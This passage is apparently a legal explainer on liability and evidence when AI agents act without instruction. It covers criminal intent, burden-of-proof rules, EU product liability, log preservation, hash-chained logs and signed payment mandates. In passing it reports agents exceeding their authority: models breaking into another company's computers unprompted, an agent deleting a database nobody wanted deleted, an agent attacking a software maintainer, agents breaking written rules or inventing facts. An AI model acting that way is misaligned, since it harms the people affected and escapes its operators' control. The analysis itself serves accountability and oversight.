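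"Nobody told it to" is not enough for a criminal defence, because people can intend a crime without describing each step. Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to get a competitor's customer list and says he doesn't care how. If he hopes it will break in, it is no defence that he never mentioned a break-in. Under federal law, a person who wilfully causes someone else to do a criminal act is punishable as if they had done it themselves. Courts have long applied this idea to people who use an innocent helper, such as a courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel. Software is easier to treat as the manager's instrument, because courts don't have to consider whether it is guilty too.

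An operator also can't escape liability by taking care not to find out what an agent is doing, because American courts treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to act deliberately to avoid learning it. An operator who suspects that an agent is using stolen passwords and switches off its log could meet both requirements. One who never looks at the log probably doesn't, because that is negligence or at most recklessness.

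What an operator learns later also counts, as it does for the copper trader who notices the pattern and lets it continue. If an operator reads a transcript in which the agent lied to a customer, and then lets the agent take the customer's payment, a jury could infer that from that point the operator meant to defraud the customer.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

OpenAI said in July that its models broke into another company's computers without human direction. If so, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, and OpenAI's best defense to a CFAA charge would be that it did not intend the access. The reasoning in the Amazon case would be of limited help to OpenAI, because it was running the models itself and had no separate user who could count as the person entering the computers.

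Cools objects that people had chosen to switch off safeguards. That is a good reason to examine their conduct, but it doesn't establish the missing intent, because someone can remove a safeguard to run a test without wanting the system to attack a stranger. The decision would be much better evidence of negligence. If the staff knew that an attack on an outsider was a serious possibility, it could also be evidence of recklessness.

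A company has no mind of its own, but under the doctrine of respondeat superior in American federal law, it is normally guilty of a crime if an employee committed it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. If an AI agent does the same thing and no employee had the necessary intent, the company may have committed no crime. A company could therefore reduce its criminal exposure by replacing staff with AI agents.

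To close this gap, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that when a company uses software to do thinking its employees once did, the law should be able to treat the software as part of the company's mind. A court would then treat the AI's intent as the company's. If an AI purchasing agent lied to suppliers to get lower prices, the prosecution would not need to find an employee who had intended the lie.

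The argument about fairness between companies is convincing. A firm that uses agents should not be safer from prosecution than a competitor whose human staff do the same thing. But a court would first have to decide that the AI had something like intent. Persistence despite obstacles, one of Gervais and Nay's factors, is some evidence of intent, but it can't easily show whether the agent understood that it had no permission to go further, which matters for crimes that require knowledge. And if a stranger hijacked the agent, the company would appear to intend an attack that the stranger had planned.

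Courts would also find it hard to adopt the proposal under existing statutes. The rule of lenity, which helped Perplexity, weighs against extending an unclear criminal law to a new kind of defendant. Legislators could make the change openly and limit it to fines on companies, so that no employee went to prison for an intention that only the software had. They could also create an offence of recklessly running an agent that breaks into computers. That seems the better choice, because a jury would only have to decide what people at the company knew about the risk and what they did about it. The offence would also apply to individual operators, who have no company to which the software's intention could be attributed.

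## Decide who must prove what

Suppose a caterer uses an agent to find new customers. One morning it emails thirty offices to say that a rival baker has failed a hygiene inspection. The accusation is false, but the offices cancel their orders with the baker, and he sues the caterer. He can show that her agent sent the emails and that he and the caterer have been on bad terms for years. She testifies that she never told the agent to mention him. The log for that morning no longer exists. After hearing them both, the judge thinks it is as likely as not that she gave the instruction.

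The law could handle this in four ways. It could make the baker prove that the caterer gave the instruction. It could make the caterer produce some evidence that the agent acted alone, after which the baker must prove that it didn't. It could presume that the caterer gave the instruction unless she proves otherwise. Or it could attribute the emails to the caterer either way. The table shows who would win, assuming that under the first three rules the caterer is liable only if she gave the instruction.

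| Rule | She offers no evidence | The evidence is evenly balanced | A complete log shows no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baker must prove the instruction | Caterer, probably | Caterer | Caterer |
| She must produce some evidence, then he must disprove it | Baker | Caterer | Caterer |
| The court presumes the instruction unless she disproves it | Baker | Baker | Caterer |
| The emails count as hers either way | Baker | Baker | Baker |

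### The victim must prove the instruction

Civil courts normally make whoever brings a claim prove each part of it. If part of the baker's claim depends on the caterer having wanted the lie, as a demand for punitive damages might, he has to prove that she wanted it.

The House of Lords applied this rule strictly in the *Popi M* (1985), a case about a ship that sank in calm weather in the Mediterranean. Her owners claimed on their insurance, arguing that a submarine had hit her. The insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought a submarine extremely improbable but found the other explanation even harder to accept, so the owners won. The Lords reversed his decision, holding that a judge who finds neither explanation convincing can rule that the party with the burden of persuasion has failed to prove its case, instead of choosing one.

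In that case, the evidence was at the bottom of the sea and neither side could get it. But the caterer could have kept the log, and she benefits from its loss. This is the main objection to using the ordinary rule for agents. The baker can still demand her configuration files and messages before trial, and he can rely on circumstantial evidence. A draft of the accusation in her notes from the day before would probably be enough.

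### The accuser must rule out another cause

Criminal courts have dealt with a similar claim about hacked computers for more than twenty years. In the "Trojan horse" defence, the defendant blames malicious software, such as a program that looks harmless but lets a stranger control the computer. *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* (Brenner, Carrier and Henninger, 2005) explains that the defendant must produce some evidence that someone else installed the software without his knowledge. The prosecution must then disprove that possibility beyond reasonable doubt.

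The best-known example is *R v Caffrey* (2003). Pinsent Masons' *Trojan defence convinces UK jury* describes it as Britain's first jury trial under the Computer Misuse Act. Prosecutors charged Aaron Caffrey, 19, with attacking the computers of the Port of Houston in Texas. Both sides agreed that the attack came from his computer. A prosecution expert found the attack program there, along with chat logs in which Caffrey apparently discussed using it, but found no Trojan. Caffrey replied, mainly in his own testimony, that a Trojan could have erased itself. The expert thought this would have left traces. The Register (2003) reported that the jury acquitted Caffrey within hours and that his barrister asked how the prosecution could ever prove that someone was not the victim of a Trojan.

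Other juries were as generous. Brenner and colleagues describe an Alabama accountant, Eugene Pitts, whom prosecutors accused of under-reporting more than $630,000 of his income. He blamed a computer virus, and the jury acquitted him even though the virus had not affected any of his clients' tax returns.

A recent English case suggests how a prosecutor can answer Caffrey's barrister. In *R v F (2025)*, Ali (2025) describes a trial in which he was the expert on hacking. The defendant faced charges over indecent images of children and said that someone had hacked his two phones. Ali found no sign of hacking on either phone, and he worked out how the files had arrived. The defendant had asked to join a group on the messaging app Telegram, and the app had automatically saved most of what the group shared. In the witness box, the defendant gave up the hacking claim and blamed friends who had used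 his phones.

Because of the automatic saving, the jury had to decide what the defendant intended. The judge told them they had to be sure he had meant to download at least one image in each category, and they convicted him on every count in less than an hour. Ali is reporting on his own work, and this is a single case, but his method would suit cases involving agents, because showing what prompted an act is more persuasive than failing to find another cause.

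An operator charged with a crime would find this defence easier to raise than Caffrey did. Experts could disagree in 2003 about whether a Trojan could erase every trace of itself, but agents are known to sometimes do things their operators never asked for. If that general fact counted as "some evidence", every operator could meet the test without saying anything about their own agent. A court should ask for evidence about the particular agent, such as its configuration file or an extract from its log.

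In the baker's civil case, this rule would force the caterer to give her version of events, which the baker could test by questioning her. After that, he would still have to persuade the judge without a log, so he would be little better off than under the ordinary rule.

### Presume the instruction unless the operator disproves it

New York has a stronger rule for cars. Section 388 of its Vehicle and Traffic Law makes an owner liable for the negligence of anyone who drives the car with the owner's express or implied permission (New York State Senate, *Negligence in use or operation of vehicle attributable to owner*, 2023). The section doesn't specify who must prove permission, so the courts decided that. Once the victim proves who owns the car, courts presume that the driver had permission, and the owner needs "substantial evidence" to rebut this. The New York Court of Appeals' *Murdza v.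 Zimmerman* (2003) explains that proof of consent often depends on the testimony of the owner, who is the victim's opponent in the case.

A bare denial isn't enough. In *Dombalic v. Cornelius* (FindLaw, 2024), the owner of a car that had collided with a police vehicle swore that the driver had stolen the car. The appeal court refused to dismiss the claim against him because he had not adequately shown that the car was stolen before the collision. The New York Appellate Digest (2015) summarises another case, in which the owner said only that his car had been "missing". He and his wife had the only keys, which turned up in the car after the accident, and the presumption stood.

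An owner is more likely to win if the driver supports the denial. Under the Second Circuit's *Country Wide Insurance v. National Railroad Passenger Corp* (2006), the outcome then depends on how strong and plausible the two denials are, and the railway company Amtrak won on that basis. An AI agent can't support its operator in this way, because its denial would be no more independent as evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession.

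Written limits can also rebut the presumption. In *Murdza*, a tobacco company had provided an employee with a van, and her boyfriend hit a pedestrian while driving it. The company's handbook allowed only employees and their licensed spouses to drive its vehicles. The court held that this rule cleared the company even if the employee had lent him the van, because employers can reasonably expect their staff to obey such rules. An operator's written rules deserve less weight, because an agent has no job to lose and enough agents have broken written rules that an operator can't safely assume theirs will obey.

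Under the car rule, a court presumes less than it would under the third rule in the table. It presumes only that the owner allowed the driver to use the car, and the owner then has to pay for careless driving that nobody wanted. The caterer already admits that she let her agent send emails, so a court that copied section 388 exactly could hold her liable for a careless email. Presuming that she asked for the lie goes further. The method still works well for agents, because the victim proves something within his reach, such as which account sent the emails, and the operator then needs more than a denial.

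### Attribute the act to the operator either way

The fourth rule makes the instruction irrelevant, as respondeat superior usually does for employees. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 has a similar rule for cars that the government has approved as able to drive themselves. If an insured car of this kind causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. An insurer would normally also have to pay if a human had been driving carelessly, so the victim has little reason to care who or what was driving.

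Under such a rule, the baker wins if he proves that the agent was the caterer's, that the accusation was false and that he lost the orders because of it, even if the caterer produces a perfect log. California's AB 316 doesn't go this far, because it only removes a defence.

The British rule works partly because drivers must have insurance. Nobody has to insure an agent, so strict attribution could ruin a private operator and still leave the victim unpaid. It is also harsh on operators when a stranger hijacks their agent, unless they can recover the money from someone else.

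### When the accident itself suggests carelessness

Res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", helps a victim who can't say exactly what went wrong. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool and injured a man in the street, who couldn't say what anyone inside had done wrong. The court held that a barrel doesn't ordinarily fall out of a warehouse unless someone has been careless, so the warehouse's owner had to explain the fall.

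Before a jury can infer negligence from an accident itself, American courts traditionally require that the accident be of a kind that rarely happens without negligence, that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused it, and that the victim did not contribute to it. In most states the jury may then infer negligence but doesn't have to. In California it must, unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary.

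The baker could use this rule only to show that the caterer was careless, because no one can tell from a barrel's fall alone whether someone pushed it. Even that would be difficult. Agents can invent facts unprompted, as Gervais and Nay's did, so a false statement may not imply that the operator was careless. The caterer also probably shares control of the agent with the companies that supply the model and the software.

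The Supreme Court of California relaxed the requirement of exclusive control in *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the court allowed him to call on all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain it. Someone harmed by an agent is in a similar position if the operator and the developer blame each other and each hold part of the record. But courts have mostly confined *Ybarra* to medical cases, so the baker shouldn't rely on it.

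### When the log is missing

A court can also draw an adverse inference, a conclusion against a party because evidence it should have kept or produced is missing. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a piece of jewellery and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. The goldsmith wouldn't produce the main stone at trial, so the judge told the jury to assume it was of the best quality that would fit the setting.

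Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is much more cautious about electronic records. It applies when a party should have preserved information for an existing or foreseeable lawsuit but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and the information can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the gap. The court must find that the party meant to deprive the other side of the information before it can presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, instruct the jury to presume this, or decide the case against that party.

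The outcome for the caterer would therefore depend on when and why the log disappeared. If her software deleted it after a week, before she had any reason to expect a dispute, the rule wouldn't apply. If she received a letter from the baker's lawyer and forgot to switch off the automatic deletion, the court could tell the jury about the gap but couldn't order them to assume the log would have hurt her case. If she wiped the log to hide an instruction, the jury could presume that it contained one, and the baker would probably win even under the ordinary burden of proof. Some state courts are stricter. New York's can allow an adverse inference when a party lost relevant evidence through negligence alone.

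Yao goes further, arguing that courts should be able to draw an adverse inference, or shift the burden of proof, against whoever controlled the logging if the log is missing, selective or self-serving. He would also treat inadequate logging as evidence that the product was defective. He presents adverse inferences and burden shifting as familiar tools, but Rule 37(e) would not support all of this, because it deals with information that a party has lost, not with logs that were never kept. If no log was kept, a court could reach Yao's result only if some other law required one, or if the court decided that a careful developer or operator would have kept one.

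Yao's focus on who controlled the logging also protects some operators. If the developer's software recorded nothing and the caterer couldn't change that, the missing log is a reason to suspect the developer's product, but it isn't evidence either way about whether she gave the instruction.

### When a bank must prove the instruction

American law already puts the burden of proof on the bank when a consumer disputes an electronic transfer from her account. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, published on GovInfo, the bank must show that the transfer was authorised or, if it can't, that the conditions for making her bear part of the loss are met. A customer who reports the problem promptly loses at most $50, and a slower one generally at most $500, according to Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes*. It also notes as a weakness that the bank investigates and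 judges a dispute to which it is a party.

This rule and the car rule put the burden on opposite sides for much the same reason: each puts it on the side better placed to show what happened. The bank designs the security checks and keeps the login records, so it has to prove that its customer gave the order. A car's owner knows who had the keys, so the owner has to prove that the driver lacked permission. But when a consumer's own agent makes the payment, the consumer may hold the records that matter, while the bank sees only a valid login.

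The bank's burden may also be easy to meet in that situation. Suppose the caterer gives her agent her personal bank login to buy a birthday present, and the agent orders a $9,000 oven. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that the law presumes a transfer is authorised if the consumer supplied the credentials, even when the agent did more than she intended. The bank would then have to prove only that the caterer handed over her login.

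That reading isn't certain. The rules were written for people who lend someone a card, and Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes, notes that they leave unclear whether an AI agent counts as a person with authority to transfer funds. As of November, it had found no guidance on this from the federal consumer finance regulator. CBA, a trade association for American retail banks, also says it is uncertain how the rules apply to payments by agents. Until this is settled, a consumer who gives an agent her bank login can't be sure of getting the money back.

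### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive gives victims more help with evidence, but mainly against developers. Agent Liability EU, a guide for businesses, explains that the directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the older directive still governs earlier ones.

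A victim who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. A manufacturer can also obtain evidence from the victim if it needs that evidence to answer the claim.

The directive then lets the court presume some of what the victim would otherwise have to prove. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use. If the victim proves a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, the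 court presumes it once the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

None of them concerns an instruction, but an autonomy claim still fits into this scheme. If an agent deletes a family's photographs and the person running it says that nobody asked it to, that statement supports the argument that the product malfunctioned. The developer then has a strong reason to search its records for a prompt that asked for the deletion. The user and the developer, who are the two likely sources of evidence, would therefore have opposing interests in how the deletion is explained.

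The directive wouldn't help the baker, because it doesn't cover lost business. It compensates individuals for death, injury, certain property damage and the loss of data they don't use professionally. It also wouldn't make the caterer liable merely for running the agent, though a business that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer.

Each member state must put the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. A victim should check the law of the country concerned, because EU directives don't by themselves create duties that one private party can enforce against another. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't contradict that law's clear wording.

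The EU "AI Liability Directive" never became law, though some web pages describe it as if it had. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help victims who sue over someone's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

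### When it is fair to ask for proof of a negative

Instructions reach an agent through only a few channels, and a complete record can cover them all. An operator's claim that she gave no instruction is therefore easier to prove than a claim never to have insulted a neighbour, which nobody can prove because it covers every conversation of a lifetime.

She still can't rule out every possibility. She might have used a second account or asked a colleague to type the prompt. But a civil court only asks whether her version is more likely than not. Once she has produced what appears to be a complete record, it seems fair to make the baker identify a specific gap in it.

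The burden of proof is unfair when it falls on someone who never had access to the evidence. Between 1999 and 2015, Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches after its Horizon accounting software showed money missing. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The defendants could rarely produce such evidence, because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the data that could have exposed the faults. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024.

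A private person whose agent runs on a developer's computers could be in a similar position. If only the developer can retrieve the full log, the court should order the developer to produce it before holding the log's absence against the user. A business that chose how its agent would log its work, and how long to keep the log, has much less reason to object if the court holds a missing log against it.

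The victim should also have to prove something first, or anyone could shift the burden of proof to an operator just by making an accusation. The baker should at least have to show that the emails came from the caterer's agent. If he does, it seems fair to presume that she gave the instruction when deciding who bears his losses. But that presumption is a poor basis for finding that she deliberately lied about a competitor, so to get punitive damages, he should still have to prove that she gave the instruction.

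### Why criminal courts can't simply reverse the burden

After the Trojan horse cases, SC Media's *Not me guv* suggested that defendants who blame malware should have to prove it. Applying that rule to AI agents would conflict with the presumption of innocence whenever the crime requires intent. An operator who says that nobody told the agent to break into a computer is denying intent, which is part of the offence. If he had to prove this, a jury would have to convict him even if it thought his story was 50 per cent likely to be true.

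In the United States, the Constitution prevents a judge in a criminal trial from telling the jury to presume that an operator intended whatever his agent did. In *Sandstrom v Montana* (1979), a judge had told the jury in a murder trial that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the jury could have taken this to mean that the defendant had to disprove intent.

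Legislators can still make defendants prove some things. In *Patterson v New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require a defendant to prove that he had killed under extreme emotional disturbance, because this excuse did not contradict any part of the offence. As in the Trojan horse cases, a court can also require a defendant to produce some evidence before it considers a defence, as long as the prosecution still has to persuade the jury.

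British courts ask whether reversing the burden of proof is proportionate. The House of Lords decided two such cases together in 2004. In *Sheldrake v DPP*, it allowed a law that made a man who was drunk in charge of a car prove he had not been likely to drive it, because he was well placed to know his own plans and the law was aimed at an obvious danger. In the other case, the defendant faced up to ten years in prison for belonging to a terrorist organisation. The Lords held that he needed only to produce some evidence that he had taken no part in its activities since it was banned, and that the prosecution then had to disprove this.

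A new offence of running an agent that breaks into computers could therefore include a defence for operators who prove they took reasonable precautions. Operators know what precautions they took and can keep records of them, so the defence resembles the one in *Sheldrake*. A British court would probably accept it more readily if the penalty were a fine rather than years in prison.

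## Secure the records before they change

An operator can destroy evidence about an agent without meaning to, just by leaving it running. Suppose the baker's lawyer writes to the caterer at noon, three hours after the emails went out, and the caterer's log still exists. If her agent runs every 30 minutes, as OpenClaw agents do by default, it has already run about six more times, and it may have rewritten its notes each time.

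The operator should therefore stop the agent and its scheduled jobs, suspend its passwords and access tokens, and copy the whole machine or account before changing anything else. Reinstalling the software can wait. Asking the agent to explain itself, as Crane did after the PocketOS deletion, can also wait, because its answers go into the same transcript and may go into its memory. If the agent runs on a developer's computers, the operator can't copy the disk and has to ask the developer to freeze the account.

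A letter demanding the records should list each one. Someone asked only for "the logs" might hand over the activity log but not the configuration file or the schedule.

| Record | What it can show | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompts | What the operator asked for, and when | Model provider, or the messaging app that carried them |
| System prompt | Standing instructions from the developer or deployer | The company that wrote it |
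| Every version of the configuration file | Which permissions and prohibitions applied at the time | Backup or version-control service |
| Scheduled jobs | What started a run, and who set it up | Hosting company |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions that affected this one | Model provider, for any notes the software sent to the model |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent did, and what it had read beforehand | The service the agent used |
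| Approvals | Who accepted a step, and what the screen told them | Supplier of the agent software, or payment provider |
| Reasoning text | The plan the model wrote before acting | Model provider |
| Model and software versions | Which model acted, and with what settings | Model provider and software supplier |
| Credentials | Which token the agent used, who created it and what it allowed | The service that issued the token |

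For the configuration file, the request should also cover the text that the software sent to the model, since OpenClaw trims large files. For credentials, it should cover the token's identifier and permissions but not the secret. The reasoning text needs the most caution because some providers give customers only a summary of it, and Ezell and colleagues warn that the text doesn't always match the reasoning that produced the action.

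### Who else holds a copy

The operator can't alter records that other companies hold. The model provider often has the most useful ones, because the agent's software has to send it everything the model reads at each step, including prompts, notes and web pages. But a provider such as Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so anyone asking for its records should give the account, the exact times and any request numbers. They also have to ask quickly. Ezell and colleagues reported that, in May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for nothing to be kept. If the operator runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the provider has no copy.

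The other companies see less. Railway received the request to delete PocketOS's data and could identify the token behind it. In the caterer's case, the thirty offices have the emails, with the routing information that mail servers add. A payment network records the amount, the merchant and the time. None of these records contains the prompt, but they can reveal that an action is missing from a log, and their timestamps help when someone later compares the timing of prompts and actions.

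In the United States, a letter doesn't normally require a company outside the dispute to preserve anything, so the baker may need a subpoena or a court order. The Stored Communications Act stops email providers from giving the contents of messages to a private litigant without consent, and courts haven't settled whether it covers prompts sent to an AI model. The baker can avoid that question by asking the court to order the caterer to download her own data from the provider. Preserving records is easier for prosecutors, who can require a provider covered by the Act to keep them for 90 days and can renew the request once.

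### What developers and deployers should keep

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store the full activity log by default, labelled with the time, the location, the model or software component, and anonymised codes for the user and session. They suggest keeping everything for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation becomes necessary. They recommend a longer initial period when an agent helps with financial decisions, can use someone's accounts to buy things, or reads material about weapons.

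They also want the developer or deployer to know, for each tool, how the agent got access, what instructions it had for using the tool, what errors occurred, and what state the tool was in before and after. An ordinary log may lack these details. A shopping agent's log, for example, might show that it pressed "buy" but not that the basket already held something from the day before. When the agent works in a browser, the log may also not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's terms in an earlier session.

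Ezell and colleagues would put less of this in the incident report itself: a redacted log, the exact model and system version, basic facts about the tools, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies. Investigators could then ask for the fuller log, internal documentation and a history of changes to the system. In a severe case, they might need access to the same version of the model to re-run the incident. That would be impossible if the developer retired the model soon after the accident, so a preservation request should cover the model as well as the records.

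Companies that test agents have their own reason to keep full logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, examines a test in which agents handle airline customers' requests. The logs showed failures that would matter in real use but did not appear in the pass-or-fail scores. An operator that records only whether each task succeeded would likewise struggle to explain an accident.

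These recommendations are voluntary but, like Singapore's framework, they could help a court decide what a careful operator would have kept.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A complete log is little use if its owner can secretly change it. A hash function can make changes detectable by turning any text into a short string, or fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint.

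In a hash-chained log, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. The table shows three entries from the caterer's morning. The fingerprints are invented and only four characters long, whereas SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64.

| Entry | Calculated from | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
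| 1. 08:58: scheduled job starts, "find new customers" | Text of entry 1 | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| 2. 09:04: caterer types "mention the baker's failed inspection" | Fingerprint 1 and text of entry 2 | 91c7 | 2b88 |
| 3. 09:06: agent sends 30 emails | Fingerprint 2 and text of entry 3 | d03e | 7e15 |

Suppose the caterer changes entry 2 to "mention our new menu". An expert who recalculates its fingerprint gets 2b88, but the log still contains 91c7, so the edit is obvious. If the caterer also replaces the stored fingerprint, entry 3's fingerprint, d03e, no longer matches, because the software calculated it from 91c7.

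She could recalculate entry 3 as well. A program can do this for a million entries in seconds, producing a consistent false log. The chain therefore reveals tampering by its owner only if somebody else has one of the original fingerprints. If the software had sent d03e to an outside timestamping service at 09:07, that fingerprint wouldn't match the 7e15 at the end of the altered log.

The mismatch would prove that someone had changed the log, but it wouldn't reveal the original words. The model provider's copy could supply them. If its version of entry 2 reproduces 91c7 and then d03e, it is the original. If the software sends out a fingerprint only once an hour, the caterer has up to an hour to rewrite entries undetected.

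A hash chain can't show that an entry is missing if the software never wrote it. If the caterer switched logging off at 09:03 and back on at 09:05, the chain would run correctly from entry 1 to entry 3 without her prompt. Software that writes an entry every few seconds, even when nothing happens, would make that gap visible. The chain also misses instructions given outside the logged channel, for example if she telephoned an employee who typed the instruction into a second account. Nor can it show whether an entry was true when it was written.

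Tidwell, a security director in the aerospace and defence industry, recommends sending an agent's logs to isolated storage where nobody can overwrite them. This prevents edits instead of just exposing them, as long as the operator doesn't control the storage. Anything that never reached the log is still missing.

### Signed permission

A digital signature can add evidence of who approved something. The signer's device signs a text with a secret key it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since.

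Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, applies this to shopping. In that version, a user who is present when the agent finds a product signs a "cart mandate" listing the exact items and price. A user who wants the agent to shop later signs an "intent mandate" that describes the purchase, sets conditions such as a price limit, and expires at a fixed time. A separate "payment mandate" shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

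If the caterer had signed an intent mandate for a birthday present costing up to $100, the $9,000 oven would fall outside it. She could prove this without producing her whole log, and the shop could have checked the mandate before accepting the order. If she had signed a cart mandate for the oven, she could hardly claim the agent chose it on its own.

A mandate is strong evidence about the purchase it describes, but it doesn't prove that the person holding the phone owned it or that she read the text. In an intent mandate, the agent's software writes its own description of what the user wants and the user confirms it, so the signed version can contain a misunderstanding. The protocol also covers only payments, so it would not have applied to the promise Heyneman's agent made.

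*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar records for other kinds of permission, building on the system that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, links the two and records what the agent may do. A website that received all three could identify the agent's user and refuse any request outside the agent's permissions.

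Such a record proves that the agent had permission to act, but not that anyone told it to. PocketOS's token allowed the agent to delete a database that nobody wanted deleted. Blycha and colleagues argue that current identity systems can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose a register that ties every agent to an identified person or company, with software that checks each action against its legal limits and records the result. A register would have let the matplotlib maintainer find out whose agent had attacked him. It would help less with operators who never register, a limit that Blycha and colleagues acknowledge.

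### The duty to keep logs in Europe

The EU's AI Act will require operators to keep logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) and any business that uses the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, though data protection law can change that period.

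These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, a regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

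Stand-alone high-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered, but the caterer's sales agent would not. Someone who runs an agent purely for personal use has no logging duty under the Act either. Even for high-risk systems, the Act mostly describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, and doesn't list prompts or tool calls. A company could keep a log that satisfies the Act and still be unable to show whether anyone gave the agent an instruction.

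The Act also protects evidence after a serious incident. The provider of a high-risk system must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is a good rule for any operator, because the natural reaction to an accident is to fix the prompt, which could make the cause harder to establish.

### Privacy and cost

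Keeping every record forever would be a bad solution because logs can hold sensitive data. An agent with access to a mailbox copies other people's messages into its log, along with their addresses, bank details and details of their illnesses. The log can also contain passwords, which makes it worth stealing. EU data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, although it lets them keep what they need for a legal claim.

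Preservation orders can be very broad. In May 2025, in a copyright suit brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. The publishers wanted the data as evidence. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In the meantime, millions of people with no connection to the case could not have their conversations deleted. A request limited to one agent's actions on one morning is much easier to justify.

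Redaction protects bystanders, but proving that there was no instruction requires a complete record. A court can appoint a neutral expert to read the whole log and show the parties only the relevant entries. If the software builds a hash chain from the entries' fingerprints, the operator can also withhold a private entry and supply only its fingerprint, and the expert can still check that the rest of the log is intact.

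Storage costs depend mostly on screenshots. An agent that saved a half-megabyte screenshot every five seconds would produce nearly three gigabytes in an eight-hour day, while the text of its prompts and tool calls would usually take up far less. A small business could reasonably keep the text for a year and the screenshots for a month, and keep both longer when someone complains, but it would find it harder to defend keeping neither.

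### Logs in American courts

American courts admit computer records fairly easily. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the baker needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what he says it is. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that a system produces accurate results, and Rule 902(14) lets one certify a copy, usually by comparing hashes. A certificate can replace a witness, but the other side can still argue that the log is wrong or incomplete.

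The rule against hearsay generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true. It doesn't stop the baker from using the caterer's own prompts against her. It usually doesn't exclude automatic entries either, because no person made them. In *United States v Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map pin and coordinates generated automatically by Google Earth were not hearsay.

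Entries written by people, such as a manager's note explaining an approval, may need the exception for business records to be admitted as evidence. It covers records that someone with knowledge made at about the time of the event, as a regular practice of the business, unless the other side shows they are untrustworthy. An account written for a lawsuit doesn't qualify. In *Palmer v Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to let a railway use a train driver's statement about a crossing accident as a business record, because the railway's business was running trains and the statement's main use was in litigation.

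An agent's later explanation of its conduct is harder to classify. If Crane testified that the agent had admitted breaking a rule, he would be repeating something that no person said. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues in an abstract (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026) that no American rule squarely prevents ordinary witnesses from repeating what an AI told them. He would extend the definition of hearsay to cover AI statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks hearsay is probably the wrong rule to apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. One advantage of Bellin's approach is that a court could admit an agent's routine log and exclude a "confession" that the operator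 obtained afterwards.

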